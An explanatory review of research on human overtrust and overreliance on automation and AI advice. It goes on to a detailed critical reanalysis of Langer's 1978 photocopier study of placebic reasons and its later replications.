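# Overtrust in automation and robots, and the Langer study of placebic information

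## What overtrust means and how it is measured

In 2016 a driver in the United States died in a crash when a white truck crossed the highway ahead of his car. The car was controlling its own steering and speed, and its camera failed to detect the truck in strong sunlight. This type of system requires the driver to watch the road at all times, yet he held the wheel for 25 seconds in the 37 minutes before the crash. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, take this as a sign that he trusted the system to do more than it could.

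Overtrust is trust in a machine beyond what its performance warrants. The research goes back to the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that people using early computer decision aids in that decade tended to accept advice even when it was clearly wrong. Researchers have since studied pilots, doctors, people led by robots and users of chatbots. The psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 experiment at a photocopier addressed a related question in social psychology, whether people attend to the reasons they hear at all. An empty reason seemed to get people to comply almost as well as a real one.

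Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it. A nurse may doubt an infusion pump and still rely on it all night because the ward has no other.

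Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how capable the machine is. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes better machines from worse ones, so a person who trusts a 99 percent accurate aid and a 60 percent accurate one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to the particular function that justified it. Liu and Hiraoka give the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car behind traffic but does not make emergency stops. A driver who has watched it brake smoothly a hundred times may expect it to make emergency stops too.

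The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, whom Liu and Hiraoka follow, instead defines overtrust as judging a machine trustworthy on a given occasion when it is not. Someone who expects a 90 percent accurate aid to be right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated by Lee and See's standard, but by Inagaki's they overtrust the aid each time they accept one of its errors. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and part of the confusion they describe is between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance.

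Nobody on the spot can observe overtrust directly. The driver cannot tell whether the system will cope with the next situation, and the system has no access to the driver's state of mind. So researchers infer overtrust, usually when someone has followed a machine that was wrong. Recent papers often call this behaviour overreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use the word for accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately, and count it as an action regardless of what the person feels.

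Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little to notice its failures. Automation bias means using a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers typically treated the two as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Manzey brought them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

A spelling checker can lead a writer into two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, the checker passes over "form" where the writer meant "from", and the writer, seeing no red line, misses it too. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice although other available evidence contradicts it. For example, the checker flags a correctly spelled surname, and the writer accepts the replacement even though the person's business card is on the desk. Without the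 card or other contradicting evidence, accepting the replacement would be a mistake but not a commission error.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for what people do with automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Use is when an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it will affect people's performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation.

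False alarms commonly cause disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose 10 flights in 10,000 develop a certain fault, and an alarm catches all 10 but also goes off on 1 percent of the healthy flights. That gives about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the fault is present is roughly one in eleven, even though the alarm classifies 99 percent of flights correctly. Crews who learn to ignore it are disusing a device that never misses a fault, but their response is understandable.

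Abuse makes it harder to blame the operator, because it can promote both misuse and disuse. Under this classification, an operator who misses a failure after six hours watching a screen that needed no attention has misused the automation, but someone else designed the job. Lee and See later linked this classification to attitudes, writing that overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. The "may" is warranted, because people also rely on machines for reasons that have little to do with trust.

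### What researchers record

The simplest measure is a questionnaire. The best-known one, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 items on which people rate a system. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated the scale for current AI applications in 2025 and developed a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on it, though people may not act on that intention. A high score alone does not show overtrust, because an excellent system warrants high trust.

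Behavioural measures are based on what people decide. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight of these reported the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the machine's advice. This measure also counts decisions that people would have made without the advice. Eight reported the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. This comes closer to measuring influence, but the experimenter has to collect an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. Pilots and drivers seldom record a judgement before an alarm sounds, so the method is hard to use outside the laboratory.

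For numerical estimates, the counterpart of switching is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that, unlike agreement and switching, take account of who was right. Ten of the 22 studies had adopted at least one of them. Relative AI reliance is how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one when the machine was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began with the right answer kept it when the machine was wrong.

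Measuring overtrust requires a different test when a person monitors a machine without getting advice from it. The experimenter makes the automation fail and compares how many failures the person catches with how many people catch when they do the same job by hand. This comparison is needed because people miss things by hand too. The test is hard to make realistic because good automation fails rarely. A realistic session yields perhaps one failure per participant, and adding more makes the machine less reliable and therefore less deserving of trust.

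### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

People's answers to trust questionnaires only partly match their behaviour. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people's trust in an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 18 percent (0.425 squared) of the variance in following. People who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence.

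Lee and See explain the gap between trust and reliance as a chain in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only as circumstances allow. A person who trusts a machine may lack the time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also weigh the machine against their confidence in their own ability. Reliance can also exceed trust. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) notes that operators under very heavy workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's fabrications, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily, more for social reasons than for its knowledge.

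In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. These students rated the chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they went along with it 61 percent of the time on the fifth question.

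Two details of the design make this look less irrational. The chatbot's fifth piece of advice was true for some students and false for others, so following it was not always a mistake. The fifth question was also the one each student had felt least sure about, with an average confidence of about 21 percent. People with almost no view of their own may follow a poor adviser because they have nothing better to go on. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues instead used the question each student had most confidently answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and only 21 percent of students followed a chatbot with the same bad record. In the rest of the experiments, ratings and reliance mostly rose and fell together.

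### One hundred cases

Behaviour also needs interpreting. For example, a person might answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a machine's help. Alone, the person would get 80 right and the machine would get 90 right. The person would be right on 7 of the machine's 10 errors. Both would therefore be right on 73 questions, only the machine on 17, and neither on 3.

| Person alone | Aid | Cases | Right if always following | Right if never following | Right with perfect selection |
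|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 | 80 | 97 |

People who always follow the aid get 90 answers right, ten more than if they ignored it. Choosing perfectly between the aid's answer and their own would get them 97, so always following it leaves 7 avoidable errors. A study can therefore truthfully report both that an aid improved people's decisions and that it led them into mistakes they would not have made alone.

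With these numbers, a person who ignores the aid completely still agrees with it in 76 cases (73 where both are right and 3 where both are wrong). An agreement fraction of 76 percent is therefore compatible with no influence. A person who always follows the aid has an agreement fraction of 100 percent but a switch fraction of only 24 percent, because the person's own answer differs from the aid's in only 24 cases.

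Researchers disagree about how to count the 3 cases where both the person and the aid are wrong. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, so it would attribute 3 such errors even to the person who never looked at the aid. Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out because the advice changed nothing. The vocabulary is also unsettled, and a third scheme, by Cabitza and colleagues, labels the 17 cases in which the aid corrects the person's mistake "beneficial over-reliance".

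Nobody should expect to achieve perfect selection. Someone who follows the aid except when they decide to override it, and who rightly overrides it in *a* of the 7 cases and wrongly in *b* of the 17, scores 90 + *a* − *b*. Overriding at random in half of all disagreements would on average gain 3.5 answers and lose 8.5, for a score of 85. More scepticism therefore raises the score only if it adds more right overrides than wrong ones. The calculation changes if some errors are worse than others. If accepting a wrong "all clear" could kill a patient and a needless second look takes ten minutes, overriding can be worthwhile even when *b* is much larger than *a*.

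The person would have avoided the 7 errors by working alone, but may not have been able to tell at the time which cases they were. When the person and the aid disagree, the aid is right in 17 of 24 cases, or about 71 percent. With no other information, the person is more likely to be right by siding with the aid, so doing so is not overtrust, even though it leads to 7 errors.

Following a machine that is wrong is therefore evidence of overtrust only if the person could have known better, either because available information contradicted the machine or because it was known to fail in similar cases. The driver in 2016 had such information in the road ahead, which it was his task to watch. Someone who asks a program about a subject they know nothing about, and cannot check the answer, may have no comparable reason to doubt it.

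## The photocopier and memo experiments of 1978

Whether someone could have known better than to follow a machine depends partly on whether people take in the information in front of them. Many social psychologists in the 1970s assumed that they do. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) questioned this assumption with three experiments, one at a photocopier and two with letters and memos.

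They had several well-known theories in mind. Consistency theories hold that people adjust their beliefs to keep them from conflicting. Social comparison theory holds that people judge themselves against others, and attribution theory holds that they work out the causes of one another's behaviour. They also included the usual explanations of why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. All of these assume that people notice what is going on and reason from it.

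Langer and colleagues asked how often people outside a laboratory attend to the details that an experimenter has chosen to vary. They did not argue that the theories were false or that people cannot think. Volunteers in a laboratory are likely to be self-conscious, which may make them think harder than usual, so a theory could fit their behaviour well and still describe little of what they do in everyday life. All three experiments therefore used people going about their ordinary business. Two decades later, Bargh and Chartrand made the same complaint about their field in *The unbearable automaticity of being*.

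### Mindlessness and scripts

Mindlessness is Langer's term for acting on a familiar pattern without attending to the details that matter. Nobody disputes that people walk or type this way, but she was interested in behaviour that looks considered, such as deciding whether to do a stranger a favour. People act mindlessly when they miss a relevant detail because they assume a situation is the same as the many earlier ones it resembles. Ignoring an irrelevant detail does not count. The opposite, mindfulness, means actively noticing things. *Psychology's own mindfulness* (2019), a history of Langer's work, points out that most research now called mindfulness research has a different origin, definition and aim.

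The familiar pattern is a script, a learned sequence of expected events that a cue can set off. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) take the idea from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson and illustrate it in *Scripts in Memory for Text* with a very short story. John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, pays and leaves. Readers use their restaurant script to infer that he ate the lasagna and that somebody brought him a bill, although the story mentions neither. People's scripts are much alike. When Bower and colleagues asked 33 students to list what happens on a visit to a restaurant, the students listed 730 actions in all, and only four of those actions appeared on just one student's list.

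For Bower and colleagues, a script helps people understand what they read and plan what they do. Langer and colleagues meant something stronger, that people can follow a script instead of paying attention. They noticed the difference late, and added a note asking readers to take "script" in their article to mean "mindlessness". But if the word just means mindlessness, saying that people complied mindlessly because they were following a script explains very little. Having a script also doesn't always stop people from noticing that something is off. Bower and colleagues found that readers remembered departures from a script that affected a character's goal better than the script's routine actions.

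Langer had already applied the idea to favours in a 1972 study with Abelson. Propaganda for Change's *Getting someone to do your dirty work* (2014), a post on a University of Warwick psychology course blog, describes the design. A woman faking a knee injury asked passers-by to make a phone call for her, mentioning her knee first to some and the favour first to others. In a second experiment she asked people to post a letter, saying either that she had a train to catch or that she had to go to Macy's, a department store.

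The content of the reason made a large difference in the letter experiment. People agreed 67.5 percent of the time when the requester had a train to catch and 32.5 percent of the time when she was going shopping. These results do not fit well with Langer and colleagues' citation of this work as evidence that compliance depended on the syntax of a request rather than its content. The order of the sentences had no overall effect, but mentioning her difficulty first helped when the reason was good and hurt when it was poor.

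The 1978 article reduced the script for favours to a formula, "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". If people follow this script, they should comply when given a reason, whatever it says. Langer and colleagues tested this with what they called placebic information, after the placebo. It has the form of a reason but adds nothing the hearer did not already know. They expected people to start thinking again if the message took an unfamiliar form or if complying took real effort.

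### At the photocopier

The subjects were 120 adults, 68 men and 52 women, who came to use a copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. An experimenter sat at a library table with a view of the machine. When someone had put their papers on it and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over, said "Excuse me, I have 5 pages" (or 20), and asked to use the machine first. One group heard only this request. A second group also heard "because I have to make copies", which is placebic because it adds no information to a request to use a copier. A third heard "because I'm in a rush", which Langer and colleagues counted as real information.

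If people pay attention to what they hear, the empty reason should work no better than no reason, because both requests carry the same information. If they follow the script, the empty reason should work as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues predicted the second result for small favours, but expected the empty reason to lose its advantage over no reason when the favour was big.

| Reason given | Small favour: share who agreed | Big favour: share who agreed |
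|---|---|---|
| None | .60 (9 of 15) | .24 (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | .93 (14 of 15) | .24 (6 of 25) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | .94 (15 of 16) | .42 (10 of 24) |

The results closely matched the predictions. With small favours, the two groups that heard a reason agreed almost equally often, and a planned comparison showed that they agreed significantly more often than the group that heard none, F(1, 114) = 6.35, p < .05. With big favours, the empty reason did not increase agreement.

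The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The rise from 60 to 93 percent amounts to five people. Almost everyone who heard any reason for a small favour said yes, so the real reason could hardly do better than the empty one. The two may have worked equally well because people did not tell them apart, or because the favour was so small that any polite request with a reason would have succeeded.

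When the favour was big, 10 of 24 people complied after hearing the real reason, compared with 6 of 25 for each of the other wordings. Langer and colleagues describe this as people responding thoughtfully instead of mindlessly, but the comparison was not statistically significant (F(1, 114) = 2.83, .05 < p < .10). It is fairly clear that the empty reason did not increase compliance with big favours, but much less clear that the real reason did.

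The test of wording across both sizes of favour is also borderline. Langer and colleagues report F(2, 108) = 3.02 with p < .05. Purdue University's *Critical Values of the F-Distribution* lists the .05 threshold as 3.087 for 100 degrees of freedom and 3.072 for 120, so 3.02 falls just short at 108. The size of the favour had a far larger effect, with people granting 38 of the 46 small favours and 22 of the 74 big ones.

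A woman who did not know the hypotheses ran half of the sessions, and a man who did know them ran the rest. More people agreed to her requests than to his, F(1, 108) = 6.67, p < .01. Langer and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the wording differed between the two experimenters, and combined their results.

### Two errors in the retelling

Writers often describe the experiment as one about jumping a queue. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2003) wrote that a confederate "tried to cut in line". The Next Web (2015) wrote that the empty reason was useless because everyone waiting at the photocopier needed to make copies. Even the linguist Mark Liberman, who corrects other parts of Kahneman's account in Language Log's *Generalization and truth*, calls it the line-cutting study.

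Each subject was alone at the copier and had not yet started. The experimenters left out anyone who was at the machine when a line had already formed, and let at least five minutes pass between subjects. Saying yes therefore took only a minute or two of the subject's own time, whereas letting someone into a queue delays everyone behind, and most people object strongly to queue-jumping. Agreeing to a brief, polite request at an empty machine is not obviously thoughtless.

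A favour counted as big when the experimenter had more pages to copy than the subject, and as small when the experimenter had fewer. Another common mistake is to treat 5 pages as the small favour and 20 as the big one. A 5-page request was big if the subject had 2 pages to copy, and a 20-page request was small if the subject had 30. After the subject answered, the experimenter returned to the table and counted the copies the subject made to determine the size of the favour.

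Under this definition, someone with 3 pages always fell into the big-favour group, whichever number the experimenter mentioned, and someone with 40 always fell into the small-favour group. Chance could put a person in either group only if they had between 6 and 19 pages. The experimenters assigned the wordings at random, so comparing the wordings within each size of favour is reasonable. But comparing small favours with big ones partly means comparing people who had long copying jobs with people who had short ones, who may have been in more of a hurry or a different sort of library user altogether. The claim that effort brings attention back depends on this comparison between small and big favours.

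### A pointless questionnaire

Langer and colleagues then used written messages, which let them vary the form of a request while keeping its content equally senseless. They mailed a five-item questionnaire to 40 people picked at random from the Manhattan telephone directory and to 40 picked from its listings of physicians. The items were odd half-questions such as "Movies or plays are the more enjoyable form of public entertainment?" The cover letter had no letterhead and gave no purpose, and it came with a stamped envelope addressed to a post office box.

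The letter either asked recipients to return the questionnaire or told them to. Half of the letters ended with thanks and the name George L. Lewis, and the rest were unsigned. Langer and colleagues assumed that people are used to signed requests and unsigned demands, so they called these congruent, and called unsigned requests and signed demands incongruent. They thought the physicians had more experience with written communication, and so expected them to return the questionnaire most often when the letter was congruent. If people were only being polite, the two groups should have responded alike.

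Two letters came back because the addressee had moved, leaving 78 people.

| Cover letter | Physicians who replied | Directory group who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request (congruent) | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Unsigned demand (congruent) | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Unsigned request (incongruent) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Signed demand (incongruent) | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Physicians returned 55 percent of the congruent letters and 32 percent of the incongruent ones. The directory group returned 20 and 37 percent, respectively. The planned comparison between physicians who received congruent letters and everyone else was significant, F(1, 74) = 5.91, p < .05. The ordinary analysis of variance showed no main effects. When Langer and colleagues broke the results down by type of letter, they found only a trend towards an interaction, F(1, 70) = 3.48, p < .08.

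Most of the physicians' result comes from one letter, the signed request. The unsigned demand was supposed to be just as familiar to them, but it did about as well as the two incongruent letters. The signed request was also the most courteous of the four, and physicians may respond better to courtesy from a stranger. Only 9 or 10 physicians received each version, too few to tell whether familiarity or courtesy explains the result.

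Langer and colleagues accepted that their idea of a normal letter suited only people like themselves. They suggested that employees probably receive signed demands and unsigned requests from their managers, which would explain the opposite tendency in the directory group. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and such an explanation can fit almost any pattern unless someone first finds out what kind of letter people are used to.

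### A memo that asked only for its own return

To deal with this problem in the third experiment, Langer and colleagues collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the Graduate Center. Sixty-eight percent were unsigned requests, such as a note asking for 20 copies of something, and the rest were split about evenly among the other three types. The unsigned request was therefore the familiar form for these secretaries.

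Forty secretaries at the Graduate Center then received a memo through the internal mail. It only asked or told them to return it immediately to Room 238. Some copies carried the name John Lewis and others only a reference number. The building had no Room 238, so the mailroom staff set the returned memos aside for the researchers.

Nine of the ten secretaries who received an unsigned request sent it back. Of the 30 who received one of the other three versions, 18 did, five to seven out of ten for each version. Langer and colleagues report the difference between .90 and .60 as significant, t(38) = 1.78, p < .05.

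That holds only for a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The University of West Florida's *Critical Values for Student's t Distribution* lists the threshold at 38 degrees of freedom as 1.686 for a one-tailed test and 2.024 for a two-tailed one. Langer and colleagues had predicted the direction, so a one-tailed test is defensible, although they did not mention using one. The small numbers are a bigger worry, because if one of the nine secretaries had thrown the memo away instead, t would have dropped to about 1.14, too low to be significant on either test.

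The experiment also assumes that a secretary who thought about the memo would not have returned it. Langer and colleagues write that this "would seem" to follow. But a secretary might well think about a strange memo, decide that somebody in the building presumably wants it back, and put it in the internal mail because that is quicker than asking around. Even in the unfamiliar forms, 60 percent of the memos came back. Part of that could be habit, and part could be people doing their job sensibly with little information. The gap between 60 and 90 percent is better evidence for scripts than the high return rate itself, because the content was equally empty in every version.

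### How far the findings reach

Langer and colleagues were more careful about their results than many who later cited them. They accepted that people must take in something about a situation before a script can start, and claimed only that this might be very little and might not be the most useful part. They also acknowledged that subjects in all three experiments may not have been on autopilot, but thinking hard about something other than the detail the experimenters had varied. The man at the copier might have been considering whether the stranger looked pleasant, or thinking about lunch. The experiments could not rule this out, because a person might be thinking about anything, so Langer and colleagues left the stronger claim as a conjecture.

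Langer and colleagues still suggested that mindlessness may be the most common mode of social interaction, though their experiments did not measure how common it is. At the copier, the pattern they called mindless appeared only with small favours. They wrote that tuning out most of the world may be an achievement, and they preferred to call such behaviour "arational", meaning systematic but neither rational nor irrational. Other psychologists soon challenged the whole interpretation, starting with Folkes's partial replication of 1985, *Mindlessness or mindfulness*.

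The study cannot show overtrust. All three experiments concern requests that people made of other people, and no machine gave anyone advice. The photocopier was only something that two people both wanted to use. The experimenters recorded compliance and did not measure trust. There was also no correct answer, so someone who let a stranger copy five pages first lost a minute but did not make a mistake.

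The copier experiment suggests the hypothesis that people may accept a machine's output more readily when an explanation comes with it, even an empty one. Researchers have since tested this with computers. The limit that Langer and colleagues placed on their finding is harder to apply to machines. At the copier, agreeing to a big favour took effort, and people refused more often. Someone using an automated aid is usually in the reverse position, because accepting its advice takes almost no effort and checking it may take a lot. If people think only when agreeing takes effort, they would have little reason to think about a machine's advice before accepting it. But the 1978 experiments did not test a case in which refusing was harder than agreeing.

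## Replications and readings of the photocopier study since 1985

The psychologist Valerie Folkes returned to the photocopier setting to test how people respond to a bad reason. An empty reason gives the hearer nothing to object to, so people might grant the favour whether or not they are listening. A selfish reason is a harder test, because people who comply with anything in the form of a reason should comply with a selfish one too.

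*Mindlessness or mindfulness* reports four studies. In the first three, experimenters approached people at copying machines and asked to go first. Folkes compared reasons the person asking could control with reasons they could not. In the first study, with 82 people, "because I don't want to wait" led to less compliance than "because I feel really sick". The second and third, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the requests Langer and colleagues had used, and the controllable reasons again led to less compliance. Neither study reproduced the 1978 results. In the fourth, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and she interpreted their pattern of compliance as a sign of in-depth processing. She concluded that people do process the reasons they hear.

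The selfish reason is hard to reconcile with the formula "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply", since "I don't want to wait" has the form of a reason as much as "I'm in a rush" does. But Folkes's contrast does not show that people notice when a reason is empty. Someone half listening could notice that a stranger is ill, or rude, and still miss that "I have to make copies" adds nothing. Her failure to reproduce the original results is weaker evidence than the contrast, because the second study had 42 people in total, fewer than the 46 in the small-favour condition in 1978, and a sample of that size can easily miss a real effect.

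### The reply and whether it can be tested

Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied to Folkes in the same journal in 1985. They said her results did not change their position that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That position is surely true, but no experiment could contradict it, because people who ignored the content of a reason would be counted as mindless on that occasion and people who responded to it as mindful.

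The reply protects the theory by falling back on a weaker claim than the 1978 article made. In that article, Langer and colleagues named two conditions that bring attention back, an effortful response and a message with an unfamiliar structure, and specified that the novelty had to be structural, not semantic. A defender of the theory therefore can't easily say that "because I don't want to wait" startled people into thinking, because only its meaning is unusual. Effort remains as an explanation, but it should apply equally to a selfish reason and a sympathetic one when the favour is the same size. Folkes's results therefore count against the 1978 version of the theory, at least for small favours.

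Langer later widened the concept. According to *Matters of mind* (1992), mindlessness can follow from a single exposure to information, particularly when an authority gives the information, when it is stated in absolute language or when it seems irrelevant at first. An experimenter could vary these conditions, but the article also holds that people can follow scripts either mindlessly or mindfully, and that even automatic processing can be mindful. In 1978, following a script had been the evidence of mindlessness. If people can also follow scripts mindfully, a person who says yes to an empty reason might be in either state, and compliance alone doesn't show which.

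Testing the theory properly requires some measure of attention other than compliance. *Mindlessly Polite* (Kaczmarek and Steffens, 2017) provides an example, although it studied sudden changes of emotion rather than empty reasons. Visitors to a German university library took a short quiz. Some then found that, contrary to what they expected, they would get nothing for correct answers and half a euro for each wrong one. As each person walked back, a woman asked them to sign a petition demanding that students be free to choose which public transport they took to the university, a freedom they already had.

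The petitioner noted whether people questioned the petition and whether they signed it, and a nine-item quiz tested their memory of her and the petition. Of the 40 people whose expectations had been upset, 28 signed and 19 raised a question or objection. Of the other 39, 17 signed and 27 raised one. The first group also remembered less, scoring 3.98 against 5.82 (correct answers minus wrong ones). The difference in questioning was significant only on a one-tailed test, and remembering a stranger's hair colour does not show that someone weighed her request. Still, the three measures could have disagreed, so the results could have contradicted the account. The experimenters in the photocopier study could also have tested memory, by asking people afterwards what reason the stranger had given.

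### Later replications

The fullest account of the later evidence is in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018), a Finnish trial of text-message reminders for teenagers to wear activity monitors. The paper converts the earlier results to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

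They knew of only one published direct replication, by Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer in 2009, and it succeeded. The empty reason and the real one increased compliance by about the same amount compared with no reason. However, Key and colleagues excluded 34 of their 163 participants for various reasons, which left 129. With a fifth of the sample excluded, the result may depend on who was dropped.

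Two other studies tested the idea in different settings. Slugoski's *Mindless processing of requests? Don't ask twice* (1995) found small effects that were slightly larger for requests people perceived as large, whereas Langer and colleagues had found the opposite. Pollock and colleagues (1998) studied a sales technique and found that reasons helped somewhat with small requests.

| Study | Comparison | Effect of giving a reason (*d*) |
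|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues, 1978 | Small favour | 0.87 |
| Langer and colleagues, 1978 | Big favour | 0.13 |
| Folkes, 1985 | Reason conditions pooled | −0.03 |
| Slugoski, 1995 | Request perceived as small | 0.15 |
| Slugoski, 1995 | Request perceived as large | 0.21 |
| Pollock and colleagues, 1998 | Small request | 0.22, or 0.43 with an additional persuasion group |
| Key and colleagues, 2009 | Empty reason against none | 0.67 |
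| Key and colleagues, 2009 | Real reason against none | 0.69 |

Heino and colleagues converted the results into these figures themselves, two of them from a published table and a graph. The studies differ too much for an average to mean much. Folkes's entry is especially hard to interpret because it pools reasons she had chosen for their expected opposite effects, so a figure near zero doesn't show that reasons make no difference.

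In their own trial, Heino and colleagues sent daily text messages to vocational school students who had agreed to wear a monitor for a week. Some students received plain reminders, and others received reminders that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Among students with usable data, the 133 who received reasons wore the monitor for an average of about 76 hours, and the 129 who received plain reminders wore it for about 75. A Bayesian analysis that included the students who had declined reminders favoured equal averages over unequal ones by about 12 to 1.

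This is decent evidence that putting "because" in a text message does little for people who have already agreed to take part. It is weaker evidence about the copier study, because the reasons were not empty, nobody asked for anything face to face, and the students had to put the monitor on and wear it until bedtime rather than just say yes to a stranger. Heino and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than about 0.3, so effects the size of those Slugoski found remain possible. They disclose that they registered the trial after recruitment had begun and collected a second wave of participants because the first had shown no difference.

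They concluded that the study of "because" may be "a degenerating research programme", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a line of research that keeps going by explaining away failures instead of predicting anything new. That seems too harsh for a literature whose one known direct replication worked. The bigger problem is that the copier finding has had very little external replication in almost fifty years. There appears to be no exact, preregistered replication, which would repeat the original wording and procedure and commit to its sample size, exclusions and analysis in advance. In a 2026 dispute over Langer's later research on the mind and healing, *Revision of Reply to Aungle et al* argued that for assessing a theory "there is no substitute for external replication".

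### What the original numbers can bear

Because there have been so few replications, much still depends on the 120 people in the 1978 study. For small favours, 9 of 15 people agreed when given no reason, 14 of 15 when given an empty reason and 15 of 16 when given a real one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The two-sided *p* is about .08 when no reason is compared with the empty reason, and about .01 when it is compared with both reasons together.

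Langer and colleagues had planned the pooled comparison, and it holds up, but it can't isolate the effect of the empty reason, which is what people usually cite the study for. Whether the empty reason did significantly better than no reason depends on which of two respectable tests is used. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, while an uncorrected chi-squared test gives a *p* of about .03. One more refusal after the empty reason would have raised Fisher's *p* to about .21.

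The size of the effect is just as uncertain. The empty reason increased agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14, so the data are compatible with an increase of about 5 to 61 points. The agreement rates for the two reasons differ by less than one point, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so it is also uncertain whether the rates are nearly equal.

Combining the small and big favours gives a different pattern. Of the 40 people in each group, 15 agreed when given no reason, 20 when given the empty reason and 25 when given the real one. Each increase is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so neither is distinguishable from chance. Only the difference between no reason and a real one is reasonably clear, with a Fisher *p* of about .04. Someone who saw only these totals would probably conclude that giving any reason helps and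 that a real one helps more.

The theory predicts an interaction in which the empty reason helps with small favours but not with big ones. The empty reason raised the agreement rate by 0.33 for small favours and by nothing for big ones, so the interaction is 0.33, with a standard error of 0.19 and a 95 percent range from roughly −0.03 to 0.70. The estimate is in the predicted direction, but the experiment was too small to establish that the empty reason worked better with small favours than with big ones.

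Writing in Language Log, Liberman also questioned the wording, pointing out that the request without a reason was also the shortest. He added that the empty reason was so odd that people may have given way out of pity or bemusement, or to avoid arguing with an idiot. People who gave way for these reasons would have heard every word, but the experimenters would have recorded the same response from them as from people who were not listening.

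### From a condition to a rule

Heino and colleagues distinguish a "naïve" version of the finding, in which reasons increase compliance, from a "weak" version, in which they do so only when the favour seems small. The 1978 article predicted the weak version, but most readers have come across the naïve one.

The best-known example is Kahneman's Nobel lecture, in which he wrote that people rejected requests without a reason and accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation. Liberman checked this against the combined results, in which people granted 37.5 percent of the requests without a reason and refused half of those with the empty reason. When the favour was big, 19 of 25 people refused the empty reason. Liberman mainly objected that Kahneman had turned a difference in how often two groups agreed into a statement about what people do, as if everyone in each group had behaved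 alike.

One reader defended Kahneman in the comments, arguing that a passing reference in a review has to be simplified, and that only the small favours were relevant because Kahneman was discussing moments when people monitor their thinking loosely. This is a reasonable defence of half the claim, since nearly everyone did accept the empty reason when the favour was small. But most people also agreed to small favours when given no reason, so it is wrong to say that they rejected those requests.

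Business writers went further and credited the word "because" itself. Heino and colleagues quote Cialdini, Goldstein and Martin's *Influence* on the "unique motivational influence of the word *because*", and cite a sales manual, a guide for negotiators and a *Psychology Today* column among the works that repeat the lesson. The experiment could not have isolated the word's effect, since both requests with a reason contained "because" and no group heard a reason without it, such as "I'm in a rush, may I use the machine?" It also did not test whether any reason will do, since it used one empty reason and one real one. Folkes's "because I don't want to wait" did worse than the alternatives even though it contains the word.

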